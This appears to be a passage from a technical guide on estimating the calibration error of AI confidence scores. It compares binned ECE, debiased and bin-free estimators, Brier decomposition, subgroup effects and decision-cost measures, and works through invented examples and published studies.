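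| Model | Discrimination | Calibration slope | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multivariate adaptive regression splines | 0.94 | 0.799 | 0.081 |
| Logistic regression | 0.95 | 0.903 | −0.039 |
| Support vector machine | 0.94 | 0.914 | −0.028 |
| Gradient boosting machine | 0.93 | 0.979 | −0.005 |
| Neural network | 0.94 | 0.995 | −0.031 |
| Random forest | 0.94 | 1.412 | 0.065 |
| K-nearest neighbours | 0.92 | 1.495 | 0.046 |

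Discrimination hardly varies between the models, but their slopes range from 0.80 to 1.50. This is good evidence against using the slope as a proxy for discrimination. The intercepts are all within 0.1 of zero, so a buyer who tested only mean calibration would have found no meaningful difference between the models.

The two models whose scores are not extreme enough are the random forest and k-nearest neighbours. The random forest averages over many decision trees, and k-nearest neighbours averages over similar past patients. Averaging tends to pull scores away from 0 and 1, which probably explains the high slopes.

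Smaller differences in the table are less reliable. Lynam and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the slopes, but the ovarian tumour test had about four times as many patients with the event, and its interval still ran from 0.83 to 1.05. The difference between 0.90 for logistic regression and 0.98 for gradient boosting could easily be due to chance.

The sign of the intercept is also easy to misread. The paper describes logistic regression and the support vector machine as slightly underestimating the chance of type 1 diabetes, but their negative intercepts mean their scores were slightly too high on average.

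### Scores of exactly 0 or 1

The regression cannot use scores of exactly 0 or 1 as they stand, because their log odds are minus infinity and infinity. Such scores are not rare. A k-nearest-neighbours model gives a score of exactly 1 whenever all the neighbours have the same label, language models sometimes give a confidence of 100%, and rounding to whole percentages turns 99.6% into 100%.

If an output with a score of 1 is wrong, no positive slope can fit the data, because any positive slope gives that output a zero probability of being wrong. Correct outputs with a score of 1 fit every positive slope equally well, so they don't help choose among them.

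Software usually avoids the problem by clipping, which moves extreme scores slightly away from 0 or 1. A calibration package on R-universe, a site that distributes R software, moves extreme probabilities to 10^−15 away from 0 or 1 before taking logarithms for one of its recalibration methods. One of the validation functions in rms, an R package for regression modelling, limits values to between −40 and 40 to avoid infinite results.

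The choice of clipping limit can determine the result. Suppose the invented test had another 100 cases with a score of exactly 1, and 97 of them were correct.

| Treatment of the 100 scores of 1 | Calibration slope |
|---|---|
| Left out | 0.63 |
| Changed to 0.99 | 0.65 |
| Changed to 0.999 | 0.57 |
| Changed to 1 − 10^−15 | 0.12 |

The outcomes are the same in every row. With the tightest clipping, three wrong outputs have log odds of about 34.5, so far from all the other cases that they largely determine the fitted line. ECE needs no clipping. It treats the 100 new cases as a group with a gap of three percentage points, and ECE for all 1,100 cases falls slightly, from 0.048 to 0.046.

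## Why binned ECE is a poor estimate

A buyer who sets a limit on calibration error wants to limit the true error, but test reports give binned ECE, which can differ widely from it. Random variation in the test sample makes binned ECE too high, while overconfidence and underconfidence that cancel within a bin make it too low. Statisticians have proposed fixes for both problems, but each fix has a drawback.

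### Chance gaps push the estimate up

Suppose a system is perfectly calibrated. Of 100 outputs with a score of 0.55, 55 will be correct on average, but in a particular test the number might be 51 or 60. ECE counts gaps in either direction as error, so these chance gaps add up.

Their expected size follows from the standard deviation of a proportion. If a bin has n cases and a true frequency of p, its observed accuracy varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). The variation is close to normal, and the average absolute deviation of a normal variable is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. The expected gap in the bin is therefore

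√(2/π) × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The table applies this formula to the bins of the invented test, for a system whose scores are exactly right.

| Score | Cases in a test of 1,000 | Expected gap | Cases in a test of 100 | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 100 | 0.040 | 10 | 0.126 |
| 0.65 | 150 | 0.031 | 15 | 0.098 |
| 0.75 | 200 | 0.024 | 20 | 0.077 |
| 0.85 | 250 | 0.018 | 25 | 0.057 |
| 0.95 | 300 | 0.010 | 30 | 0.032 |
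| Expected ECE | 1,000 | **0.021** | 100 | **0.067** |

This perfectly calibrated system would almost always pass an ECE limit of 0.05 with 1,000 cases, but with 100 cases its expected ECE is above the limit, and it would fail roughly three tests in four.

Using more bins increases the excess. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) calculates it for squared gaps, using a perfectly calibrated system whose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. With K equal-width bins and n cases, the expected squared error is about K/(6n). For 15 bins and 1,000 cases, that is 0.0025, with a square root of 0.05. A limit of 0.05 on root-mean-square ECE would therefore reject this system nearly half the time.

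Binned ECE overestimates error most for well-calibrated systems. Chance is about as likely to shrink a bin's gap as to widen it if the true gap is large, but can only widen a true gap of zero. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated systems with known errors, using the root-mean-square version of ECE and equal-width bins. Even with 5,000 cases, the estimate for a perfectly calibrated system could be two percentage points too high. With 200 cases, an estimate of 12% could mean a true error of 5% or 8%, depending on how the scores were distributed.

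One correction, called debiasing, estimates the excess and subtracts it. Kumar and colleagues took a simple formula for this from meteorology. The tester subtracts accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / (n − 1) from each bin's squared gap, where n is the number of cases in the bin. In the invented test, this lowers the average squared gap from 0.0027 to 0.0017 and its square root from 0.052 to 0.042, so the system now passes a limit of 0.05 that it had failed. Kumar and colleagues also proved that debiasing reduces the number of test cases needed to estimate the binned error to within a fixed percentage, from roughly proportional to the number of bins to proportional to the square root of that number.

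Absolute gaps have no such formula, so Kumar and colleagues simulate extra noise around each bin's observed accuracy, measure how much the ECE rises, and subtract that rise from the original ECE. In the invented test, this lowers the ECE from 0.048 to 0.043. About nine tenths of the correction comes from the two lowest bins, where the gaps are small compared with the noise.

For a perfectly calibrated system, this second method removes only about 41% of the excess. The system's observed gaps are pure noise, and adding an equal amount of noise increases them by a factor of √2, not 2. In the test of 100 cases, the correction lowers the perfect system's expected ECE from 0.067 to 0.039, which is below the limit but still far from zero. Kumar and colleagues offer no proof for the method, although it improved the estimates in their experiments on image classifiers. Neither form of debiasing corrects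 for errors that binning hides.

### Opposite gaps cancel inside a bin

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) gives an extreme example of hidden error. Each case is a number X drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the event happens exactly when X is between 0.25 and 0.75. The system's score is (1 − ε)/2 + εX, where ε is small. If ε is 0.1, the scores run from 0.45 to 0.55.

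The event always happens at scores between 0.475 and 0.525 and never happens at other scores. Since every score is close to 0.5, every gap is too, and the true calibration error is exactly 1/2.

Suppose a tester uses two bins, divided at 0.5. In each bin, the event happens half the time. The mean score is 1/2 − ε/4, or 0.475, in the lower bin and 0.525 in the upper bin. Both bins have a gap of ε/4, so the binned ECE is 0.025, a twentieth of the true error.

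Cancellation can also occur with a less strange pattern. Nixon and colleagues give the example of a system with 450 outputs scored 0.52, all wrong, and 550 scored 0.58, all correct. With ten equal-width bins, all 1,000 outputs fall in the same bin, where the mean score is 0.553 and the accuracy is 0.55, so the ECE is 0.003. With 15 bins, a boundary at 0.533 separates the two groups and the ECE rises to 0.465.

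Specifying the bins in a contract in advance doesn't solve the problem. Kumar and colleagues proved that for any fixed set of bins and any system that scores on a continuous scale, some population of cases has a binned error of 0 and a true error of at least 0.49.

Narrower bins allow less cancellation, and Chatterjee and Barber take this idea nearly to its limit by comparing cases two at a time. Their measure, rankECE, has three steps.

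1. Sort the test cases by score.
2. For each case, subtract the score from the outcome, which is 1 if the output was correct and 0 if it was wrong.
3. Multiply the results for each pair of neighbours, and average the products.

The average estimates the squared calibration error. For example, if outputs with a score of 0.95 are correct 88% of the time, the difference in step 2 is 0.05 for a correct output and −0.95 for a wrong one, which averages −0.07. Because neighbours' outcomes are independent, the product of their differences averages (−0.07)², or 0.0049, which is the squared calibration error for these outputs. If the scores were right, the product would average zero, so chance would not inflate the estimate.

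In the example with scores from 0.45 to 0.55, neighbours nearly always have the same outcome, so the products are about 0.25. The square root of their average is 0.5, the true error that the estimate with two bins missed. In general, the expected value of rankECE is never above the squared true error and is below it by at most (V + 1)/n, where V is the total distance that the gap moves up and down as the score goes from 0 to 1. V is about 2 in this example, so with 1,000 cases the shortfall is at most about 0.003.

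However, rankECE is noisier than the debiased five-bin estimate. If the accuracies in the invented test are the true frequencies, the squared error is 0.0027. With 1,000 cases, rankECE would have a standard error of nearly 0.006, and the estimate would be negative in roughly a third of tests. The debiased five-bin estimate of the same quantity would have a standard error of about 0.0014.

Chatterjee and Barber also tested rankECE on four language models that classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. On average, rankECE was closer than binned estimates to a reference value computed from 50,000 reviews. But each result is an average over 100 samples, so it doesn't show how much the estimate can vary from one sample to another. That variation matters to a buyer, who usually has only one sample.

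### Different bins produce different winners

Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins, which balances noise against cancellation, grows with the size of the test set. It also depends on the shape of the true calibration curve, which the tester doesn't know.

A poor choice of calibration metric can change which system looks best. Nixon and colleagues applied eight recalibration methods to one network that classifies CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. When they ranked the results by 32 versions of calibration error, six of the eight methods came first under at least one version. Temperature scaling came first by ordinary ECE but dropped to fifth when they changed only the bins, from equal width to equal counts.

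They also ranked the methods with 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.37 for equal-width bins and 0.59 for equal-count bins, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Recalibrated systems tend to have small errors, so chance probably explains some of the differences between the rankings.

Roelofs and colleagues tested how well ECE identifies which of three recalibration methods gives the lowest error for each of ten image classifiers. Their reference was a smooth curve fitted to each classifier's results. Standard ECE, with 15 equal-width bins, picked the same method as the reference for three of the ten classifiers, about as many as guessing would. The sample is small and the reference is itself an estimate, but this is poor support for using ECE to choose between products.

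Equal-count bins are the easiest fix. For squared gaps, every occupied bin adds about p(1 − p)/N to the expected error of a perfect system, where N is the total number of test cases, regardless of how many cases the bin holds. Equal-width binning puts many bins in the middle of the range, where p(1 − p) is largest, even though neural networks seldom give those scores. With equal-count binning, most of the bins are near the top of the range, where p(1 − p) is small. Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-count bins reduced the bias of every binned estimator they tried. The drawback, which Nixon and colleagues point out, is that a bin can become very wide where scores are sparse, so overconfidence and underconfidence are more likely to cancel within it.

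Roelofs and colleagues also propose a way to choose the number of bins. The tester starts with two equal-count bins and adds more until one bin has lower accuracy than the bin below it. The rule assumes that the probability of being correct never falls as the score rises, so any drop in accuracy must be noise. With this rule, ECE agreed with the reference for seven of the ten classifiers.

The assumption is reasonable for networks trained in the usual way, but when the assumption is false, the rule fails badly. In Angelopoulos and colleagues' example, the frequency rises and then falls. With three bins, the tester would see a dip, return to at most two bins, and report an error of about 0.025 or less.

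A tester can also estimate calibration error without bins. One way is to draw a smoothed calibration curve, estimating the accuracy at each score from nearby cases and giving the closest cases the most weight. The average absolute distance between this curve and the scores is an estimate of calibration error that medical statisticians call the integrated calibration index. The average gap of 0.047 in the CalibrationCurves example is one such estimate.

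Smoothing avoids sudden jumps at the edges of bins, but the tester must still choose how wide a range of scores to average over. Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out within a range that is too wide, while too narrow a range makes the estimate noisy. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), a study of language models, uses a width of 0.05 for its smoothed curves, and *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026) uses 0.1. Roelofs and colleagues tested a smoothing method that sets the width automatically. Of all the estimators they tried, it was the least biased on perfectly calibrated systems but by far the most biased on realistic ones.

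With cumulative differences, the tester doesn't have to choose a width. The tester sorts the cases by score and keeps a running total of outcome minus score. The result is the total's greatest distance from zero, divided by the number of cases. Roelofs and colleagues mention a version modelled on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard way to compare two distributions.

In the invented test, the running total is +3 after the lowest bin and falls to −42 by the end, so the cumulative difference is 0.042. A perfectly calibrated system with the same scores would average about 0.015, compared with 0.021 for binned ECE, because chance surpluses and shortfalls partly offset each other in the running total.

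Real errors offset each other too. In the example with scores from 0.45 to 0.55, the running total falls, rises and falls again, and the cumulative difference is about 0.13, which is five times the binned ECE but only about a quarter of the true error.

### Tiny changes in the scores can transform the true error

The example also shows a problem with the true calibration error itself. A system that gave every case a score of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated, because the event happens half the time. If ε is 0.001, the example's scores run from 0.4995 to 0.5005 and the true error is 1/2. An operator whose screen shows whole percentages would see 50% in every case with either system. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) lists this discontinuity among the main drawbacks of ECE.

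When scores are continuous, no two test cases have exactly the same score, so no test can rule out a jagged pattern in which the outcome is certain at every score but flips between correct and wrong from one score to the next.

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a formal version of this. Suppose a tester wants a method whose upper bound on the true error is correct at least 95% of the time, whatever the population. If a system's scores are continuous, then at least 95% of the time the bound will be no lower than the average distance between the scores and the individual outcomes. That distance is about 0.28 for a perfectly calibrated system with scores like those in the invented test, so no number of test cases would let the tester certify an error below 0.05.

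A related result in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) is that the number of cases needed to estimate the true error can grow with the square root of the number of possible inputs. For a system that reads photographs, the number of possible inputs is practically unlimited.

These results rule out guarantees that hold for every population, but estimation is still possible if the true frequency changes gradually with the score, because cases with similar scores are then informative about each other. Every estimate described so far depends on this assumption. Chatterjee and Barber prove that rankECE approaches the squared true error of any one system as the test grows, although no single test size is enough for all systems. Gradual change is plausible for most trained models, but a buyer can't confirm it from the test results.

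A tester can avoid this problem simply by testing the rounded scores that the operator sees. If the display has only a few possible values, each value can have its own bin, so errors can't cancel within a bin. Suppose a display showed only the five mean scores in the invented test. Another theorem from Angelopoulos and colleagues shows that the tester could then add a margin of √(2 ln(1/0.05)/n) to the measured ECE and be 95% confident that the true error was no higher. With n = 1,000 cases, the margin is 0.077 and the bound is 0.125. This guarantee is weak, and it requires a coarser display.

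Błasiok and colleagues measure a different quantity, the distance from calibration, which is the smallest average change in the scores that would make the system perfectly calibrated. In the example, moving every score to 0.5 would achieve this with an average change of ε/4, so the distance is at most 0.025 when ε is 0.1. The distance shrinks smoothly to zero with ε, and it is never larger than the true calibration error.

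Testers can put an upper bound on this distance without assuming anything about the population, but the bound in Angelopoulos and colleagues' book includes the same margin of 0.077 for 1,000 cases. So testers could not use a test of that size to show that the distance is below 0.05.

Smooth ECE, which Błasiok and Nakkiran designed as a practical measure based on this distance, averages the differences between outcomes and scores over nearby scores. The tester doesn't have to choose the width of the averaging, because it is set to equal the resulting error. Large test sets can strain a computer's memory. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) cut its test data to 5,000 cases to draw its smooth ECE plots.

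A small distance from calibration is a weaker guarantee than a small true error. Suppose the scores in the example are for smoke alerts, ε is 0.1, and an operator sends a crew whenever the score is above 0.525. Going by the scores, more than half of these alerts should be fires, but none of them are, even though the distance from calibration is at most 0.025.

### An estimate that errs on the low side

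*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) introduced a measure of the same name that uses different cases to find the errors and to measure them, so chance doesn't push the estimate upward.

1. Split the test cases into five parts.
2. On four of the parts, train a recalibration model that estimates the true frequency from the score.
3. For each case in the remaining part, check whether the model's estimate is below or above the score. If it is below, record score minus outcome. If it is above, record outcome minus score.
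4. Repeat with each part in turn, and average the results.

In the earlier example, outputs with a score of 0.95 are correct 88% of the time. If the recalibration model correctly finds that the score is too high, each correct output contributes −0.05 and each wrong one 0.95, for an average of 0.07, which is the true gap. If the model wrongly finds that the score is too low, the average is −0.07. Mistakes therefore lower the estimate, so on average it can't exceed the true error. For a perfectly calibrated system, the average is zero whichever direction the model picks.

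Only the direction matters, so even a crude recalibration model can work well. The tester can also report overconfidence and underconfidence separately. The calculation takes about 1.6 seconds per 1,000 cases on a laptop.

Berta and colleagues trained 176 binary classifiers on real tabular data, then replaced the outcomes with simulated ones so that they knew the true error. The test sets had between 915 and 10,177 cases. Most estimators that find and measure errors on the same cases overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of trials, compared with 13% to 34% for the versions of V-ECE.

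V-ECE with a simple recalibration curve estimated absolute gaps most accurately. Standard V-ECE did no better than ordinary binned ECE with 15 equal-count bins, which is the best evidence for keeping the simple measure. Estimators that reuse the same cases were also better at ranking the eight models trained on each dataset. With more than two classes, V-ECE had a clearer advantage and was the most accurate estimator on every measure. These results may not carry over to images or text. The simulated outcomes also came from another model's estimate of the calibration curves, which may differ from the real ones.

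For the yes-or-no classifiers, the median V-ECE estimate was 84% of the true error. At that ratio, a system with a true error of 0.055 would measure about 0.046 and pass a limit of 0.05. A V-ECE just below the limit is therefore weak evidence that a system should pass, although one well above it is strong evidence that the system should fail. In a small test, by contrast, chance inflates binned ECE, so a good system can easily fail. Berta and colleagues prove that no unbiased estimator exists even in the simplest setting, so the choice of estimator partly determines whether the buyer or the vendor bears the risk of a wrong result.

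## What a calibration error of zero does not show

Even if a tester could avoid all these estimation problems and measure the true calibration error exactly, an error of zero would not show that the scores are useful, or that they stay calibrated in the conditions where a particular operator works. An acceptance limit requires only that the error be small, and a small error also does not show at which confidence levels the scores are wrong, or whether they are too high or too low.

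### A constant score can have zero error

The easiest way to get an ECE of zero is to display the system's overall accuracy beside every output, as the smoke detector did by showing 60% on every alert. In the invented test, a system that always displayed 0.758 would be perfectly calibrated, but the operator could not use its scores to judge which outputs were more likely to be correct.

Murphy's split of the Brier score exposes the problem. Take the outputs with a score of s, and let q be the share of them that are correct. For these outputs, the mean squared difference between score and outcome is (s − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is the calibration gap, squared. The second is the uncertainty that remains for an operator who knows q. If p is the overall accuracy, the average of q(1 − q) over all outputs equals p(1 − p) minus the average of (q − p)². Therefore

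Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty,

where reliability is the average of (s − q)², resolution is the average of (q − p)², and uncertainty is p(1 − p). Lower scores are better. Resolution is large when the accuracy at different scores differs widely from the overall accuracy, so it measures what the scores add to knowing the average.

| Scores displayed on the invented test | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
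|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.0027 | 0.0108 | 0.1834 | 0.1753 |
| 0.758 on every output | 0 | 0 | 0.1834 | 0.1834 |
| Each bin's actual accuracy | 0 | 0.0108 | 0.1834 | 0.1726 |

The constant score has a lower ECE than the original scores but a worse Brier score. Suppose a check costs 2 and accepting a wrong output costs 10. An operator should then accept outputs with scores above 0.8. An operator who always sees 0.758 checks everything, at a cost of 2 per output. With the original scores, the operator accepts the outputs in the two highest bins, and the average cost falls to 1.76 per output despite the miscalibration.

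A limit on the Brier score would be a poor substitute for a limit on ECE, because its uncertainty term depends on how hard the cases are. If 95% of outputs are correct, a constant score of 0.95 has a Brier score of 0.0475, far better than any in the table. A fair test compares a system's Brier score with that of a constant score on the same cases. Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, call a system that gives such a constant score the base rate forecaster and judge other forecasters by how much they improve on it.

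*Beyond ECE* (Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja, 2026) proposes a simpler check called confidence-weighted accuracy, which is the sum of the scores of the correct outputs divided by the sum of all the scores. It equals ordinary accuracy if every output has the same score, and it reaches 1 if every wrong output has a score of 0. In the invented test it is 0.775, compared with an accuracy of 0.758. This small gain is consistent with the Brier split, in which resolution is only 6% of the uncertainty.

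### An average can hide the scores that matter most

The invented test has an ECE of only 0.048, but 12% of the outputs in its top bin are wrong, which is 2.4 times the 5% that the scores imply.

The traditional remedy is the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.07 here. Unlike ECE, it doesn't shrink when most cases fall in other bins. However, it counts a bin with one case as much as a bin with 300. In Khaitan and colleagues' test on open conjectures, the maximum calibration error is 0.90, based on a single problem. The measure also treats a seven-point gap the same anywhere on the scale. At a score of 0.55, such a gap would mean 52% errors instead of 45%, which few operators would notice.

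Martin-Maroto and colleagues instead measure each gap relative to the error rate that the score implies. Their calibrated size ratio is

(1/N) × Σ 1/(1 − score), summed over the wrong outputs only.

A wrong output with score c adds 1/(1 − c) to the sum, which is 2 for a score of 0.5, 20 for 0.95, and 100 for 0.99. If the system is calibrated, a share 1 − c of the outputs with score c are wrong, so the expected ratio of the sum to the number of outputs is 1. A higher ratio indicates overconfidence and a lower one underconfidence.

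| Score | Cases | Errors implied by score | Actual errors | Actual ÷ implied | Added to ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 100 | 45 | 42 | 0.93 | 0.09 |
| 0.65 | 150 | 52.5 | 54 | 1.03 | 0.15 |
| 0.75 | 200 | 50 | 60 | 1.20 | 0.24 |
| 0.85 | 250 | 37.5 | 50 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.95 | 300 | 15 | 36 | 2.40 | 0.72 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 242 | | **1.54** |

The ratio of 1.54 means that a calibrated system would need about 1,540 cases to make as many errors as this one made in 1,000. The top bin accounts for 78% of the ratio's excess over 1, compared with 44% of the ECE. For a calibrated system, the standard deviation of the ratio is the square root of the sum of score/(1 − score) over all cases, divided by N. Here that is 0.09, so the observed ratio is six standard deviations above 1 and can't plausibly be due to chance.

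Martin-Maroto and colleagues prove that a low ECE does not rule out this kind of error. For any test of N cases with at least one wrong output, it is possible to assign scores that give an ECE below 1/N and a ratio as high as one likes. For example, in a test of 1,000 cases, a single wrong output with a score of 0.999999 adds 1,000 to the ratio but at most 0.001 to the ECE.

They also tested models on 15 real datasets, with and without recalibration. Isotonic regression, a recalibration method, replaces the scores with a rising staircase fitted to a separate set of cases. If all the outputs on the top step are correct in that set, the step gets a score of exactly 1, and later errors there are penalized heavily. The ratio was more than three standard deviations too high on 10 of the 15 datasets after isotonic regression, compared with 2 without recalibration. After Platt scaling, which fits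 a smooth S-shaped curve, it was that high on none. This is strong evidence against using isotonic regression in systems where operators accept the highest-scoring outputs without checking them.

The ratio is undefined for scores of exactly 1, so the tester has to clip them. Its standard deviation can be very large when scores cluster near 1. For one set of simulated scores it averaged 12.6, so even a ratio of 10 would not have been unusual. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel. Suppose half of a system's outputs score 0.9 and are wrong 15% of the time, and the other half score 0.5 and are wrong 25% of the time. The ratio is 1, although the true calibration error is 0.15.

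### Overconfidence and underconfidence cause different mistakes

ECE adds up gaps without regard to direction, but operators rely too much on outputs whose scores are too high and too little on those whose scores are too low. In the earlier example with costs of 1 and 10, a gap of 0.35 raised the operator's cost by 3 when the score was too high, but by only 0.5 when it was too low.

Whether overconfidence or underconfidence is worse depends on how much a check costs relative to a wrong output. Suppose a wrong output costs 10 and a check costs k. Trusting an overconfident score can waste at most 10 − k, because the operator could have paid for a check instead. Trusting an underconfident score can waste at most k, the cost of an unnecessary check. Overconfidence can therefore do more harm when a check costs less than half as much as a wrong output, and underconfidence can do more harm when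 it costs more than half.

The tester can easily report the two directions separately. In the invented test, the overconfident bins contribute 0.045 to the ECE and the underconfident bin contributes 0.003. The labels "overconfident" and "underconfident" can be confusing when the score is the probability of an event. If a smoke detector displays 20% for a set of pictures and 40% of them show smoke, its score is too low and it is likely to miss a fire.

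### Opposite errors in two groups can cancel

Calibration averages over all cases with the same score, and those cases may differ in ways that matter. Suppose a smoke detector raises 800 alerts, half in clear weather and half in fog.

| Score | Alerts in each weather | Fires in clear weather | Fires in fog | Fires overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 200 | 198 (99%) | 170 (85%) | 368 of 400 (92%) |
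| 0.60 | 200 | 150 (75%) | 90 (45%) | 240 of 400 (60%) |

Overall, the ECE is 0, the slope is 1 and the intercept is 0. Within each weather condition, the ECE is 0.11. The detector is overconfident in fog and underconfident in clear weather, by the same amounts.

If a check costs 1 and a wasted dispatch costs 10, an operator sends a crew on every alert with a score of 0.92 without checking first. Wasted dispatches then cost an average of 0.1 per alert in clear weather but 1.5 in fog, where checking would have been cheaper. At a foggy coastal station, most alerts come in fog, so a calibration error of zero on the whole test set is little help to the operator.

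If the tester can name the relevant conditions in advance, they can test calibration in each. But each condition has fewer cases than the full test, so the gaps due to chance are larger. For a condition with a fifth of the cases, they are about 2.2 times as large. When the conditions are unknown, the tester can draw a grouping diagram, one of the plots in Lane's review. It splits the cases in each bin into the two groups whose accuracies differ most, and shows both accuracies beside the bin's average. The tester needs the system's inputs to make the split, and should measure the difference on fresh cases, since a search for the largest difference will find one by chance.

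Multicalibration, a concept from research on algorithmic fairness, requires calibration in many groups at once, including groups that overlap. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) uses a definition with a tolerance α. In every group, after setting aside at most a share α of the cases, the outcome frequency at each score must be within α of that score. Multicalibration falls between ordinary calibration and the strong calibration that Van Calster and colleagues consider unrealistic. How close it comes to strong calibration depends on how many groups the tester lists.

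### Operators have information of their own

The operator at the coastal station can see the fog, which the score may not reflect. Such knowledge is a main reason for having an operator, but Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that calibrated scores can prevent a sensible operator from using it well.

Their argument starts with an operator who forms an opinion about each output before seeing the score. They assume the operator is rational in a modest sense, so that an operator who would accept one output would also accept another with a higher score, or one the operator felt surer about, other things being equal. They then construct cases in which the scores are perfectly calibrated and the operator's own confidence is a reliable guide on average, but every decision rule that fits this assumption is worse than the best possible rule.

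The table follows the pattern of their smallest example, with numbers chosen for checks that cost 1 and wrong outputs that cost 10. It shows the share of correct outputs for each combination of score and operator's confidence. The six combinations that occur are equally common.

| Operator's own confidence | Score 0.72 | Score 0.78 | Score 0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.60 | – | – |
| Medium | 0.60 | 0.96 | – |
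| High | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.96 |

The accuracy in each column averages to that column's score, so the system is perfectly calibrated. The operator's confidence is also informative, since accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.78 to 0.84 down the rows. The policy with the lowest average cost, 0.70, accepts the three combinations that are correct 96% of the time and checks the others. But at a score of 0.78, this policy requires the operator to accept outputs they feel moderately sure about and check those they feel very sure about. A reasonable person would not do that without long experience of the system. The best policy that never treats lower confidence as a reason to accept an output is to accept only those with a score of 0.96, which has an average cost of 0.90 and makes no use of the operator's own knowledge.

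The problem disappears if the scores meet a condition that Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call human alignment. The share of correct outputs must not fall when the score and the operator's confidence each stay the same or rise. The scores in the table break this condition at 0.78, where the share drops from 0.96 to 0.60 as the operator becomes more confident. If the scores are perfectly aligned, at least one optimal policy respects the natural order.

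If the share can fall by up to α once a small fraction of cases is set aside, the extra cost is at most α times a constant that depends on the costs. With costs of 1 and 10, the constant is 14.5, so a tolerance of 0.05 allows up to 0.73 in extra cost per output, nearly the cost of a check. The guarantee is therefore useful only when alignment is very close.

One way to achieve alignment is to make the scores multicalibrated across the operator's levels of confidence. The operator would have to record an opinion first, and the system would adjust its score in response. Operators with different knowledge could then see different scores for the same output.

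The 2023 paper's evidence is suggestive at best. It uses existing data in which 471 people made predictions on four tasks, before and after seeing an AI's confidence. With the AI's help, people discriminated better than the AI alone on only one task, recognising cities in photographs, where the scores were also close to perfectly aligned. The other tasks fit the theory less well. The largest violation of alignment was greater when people guessed incomes from census data (0.298) than when they dated paintings (0.058), yet assisted people nearly matched the AI on incomes (0.799 against 0.800) and fell well short of it on paintings (0.820 against 0.867). The tasks differ in many other ways, and the paper calls for a controlled experiment.

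Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, ran an experiment with 703 people. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw an AI's confidence, which was perfectly calibrated by design, and could change their guess. The researchers varied how well the AI's confidence aligned with participants' own confidence by biasing which cards participants saw. When a first guess was wrong, participants in the better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to switch to the best guess.

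That comparison is confounded because the groups also saw different cards. A fourth group saw the same selection of cards as the least aligned group but received scores adjusted by multicalibration. The adjustment reduced the largest violation of alignment from 0.20 to 0.12, but the share of best guesses rose by only about two percentage points. The experiment supports the direction of the argument, but the one practical remedy it tested had a small effect.

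### Measures based on the cost of decisions

Another approach defines calibration error by its cost to the people who trust the scores. The table shows the average cost per output in the invented test when a wrong output costs 10 and the price of a check varies.

| Cost of a check | Accept above | Original scores | 0.758 on every output | Each bin's actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
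| 1 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.76 | 2.00 | 1.76 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 2.21 | 2.42 | 2.21 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 2.42 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

When a check costs 0.6 or 1, operators who trust the original scores do worse than operators who see only the overall accuracy, even though the original scores have the better Brier score, which averages over many possible costs. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that forecasts can do well on one such score and still serve some of their users poorly.

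An alternative, U-calibration error, compares the original scores with a constant score equal to the overall accuracy, and takes the worst result over all possible decisions with payoffs in a fixed range. If it is close to zero, nobody who trusts the original scores does much worse than they would with the constant score. That would rule out the earlier case, in which an operator who trusted scores with a perfect slope and intercept did worse than by accepting everything.

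A U-calibration error of zero does not imply calibration. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) describes a forecaster who predicts 0.25 for events that never happen and 0.75 for events that always do. Trusting these forecasts is never worse than using the average of 0.5, so the U-calibration error is zero, but the ECE is 0.25. If these were an AI system's confidence scores, an operator who accepted only outputs scored above 0.9 would needlessly check the outputs scored 0.75, which are always correct.

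Hu and Wu's own measure, calibration decision loss, is based on the stricter comparison, with the last column of the table. It is the most that anyone could gain in any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1 by replacing each score with the true frequency. It is zero only for a calibrated system. A tester can estimate it to within a factor of two by looking only at decisions with a single threshold. For the invented test, the worst threshold is 0.95, and the calibration decision loss is between 0.022 and 0.044.

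Hu and Wu also prove that the decision loss is at least the square of the ECE and at most twice the ECE. A small true calibration error therefore limits the decision loss, and the actual loss is often below that limit. In their example, a forecaster says 0.4 when the chance of rain is 0.2, and 0.6 when it is 0.8. The ECE is 0.2, but a person who takes an umbrella when the forecast is above 0.5 loses nothing. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) gives a tighter limit for a choice between accepting and checking an output. The extra loss per output is at most the ECE times the loss from a wrong output. In the invented test, that limit is 0.48, and the actual extra loss never exceeds 0.21.

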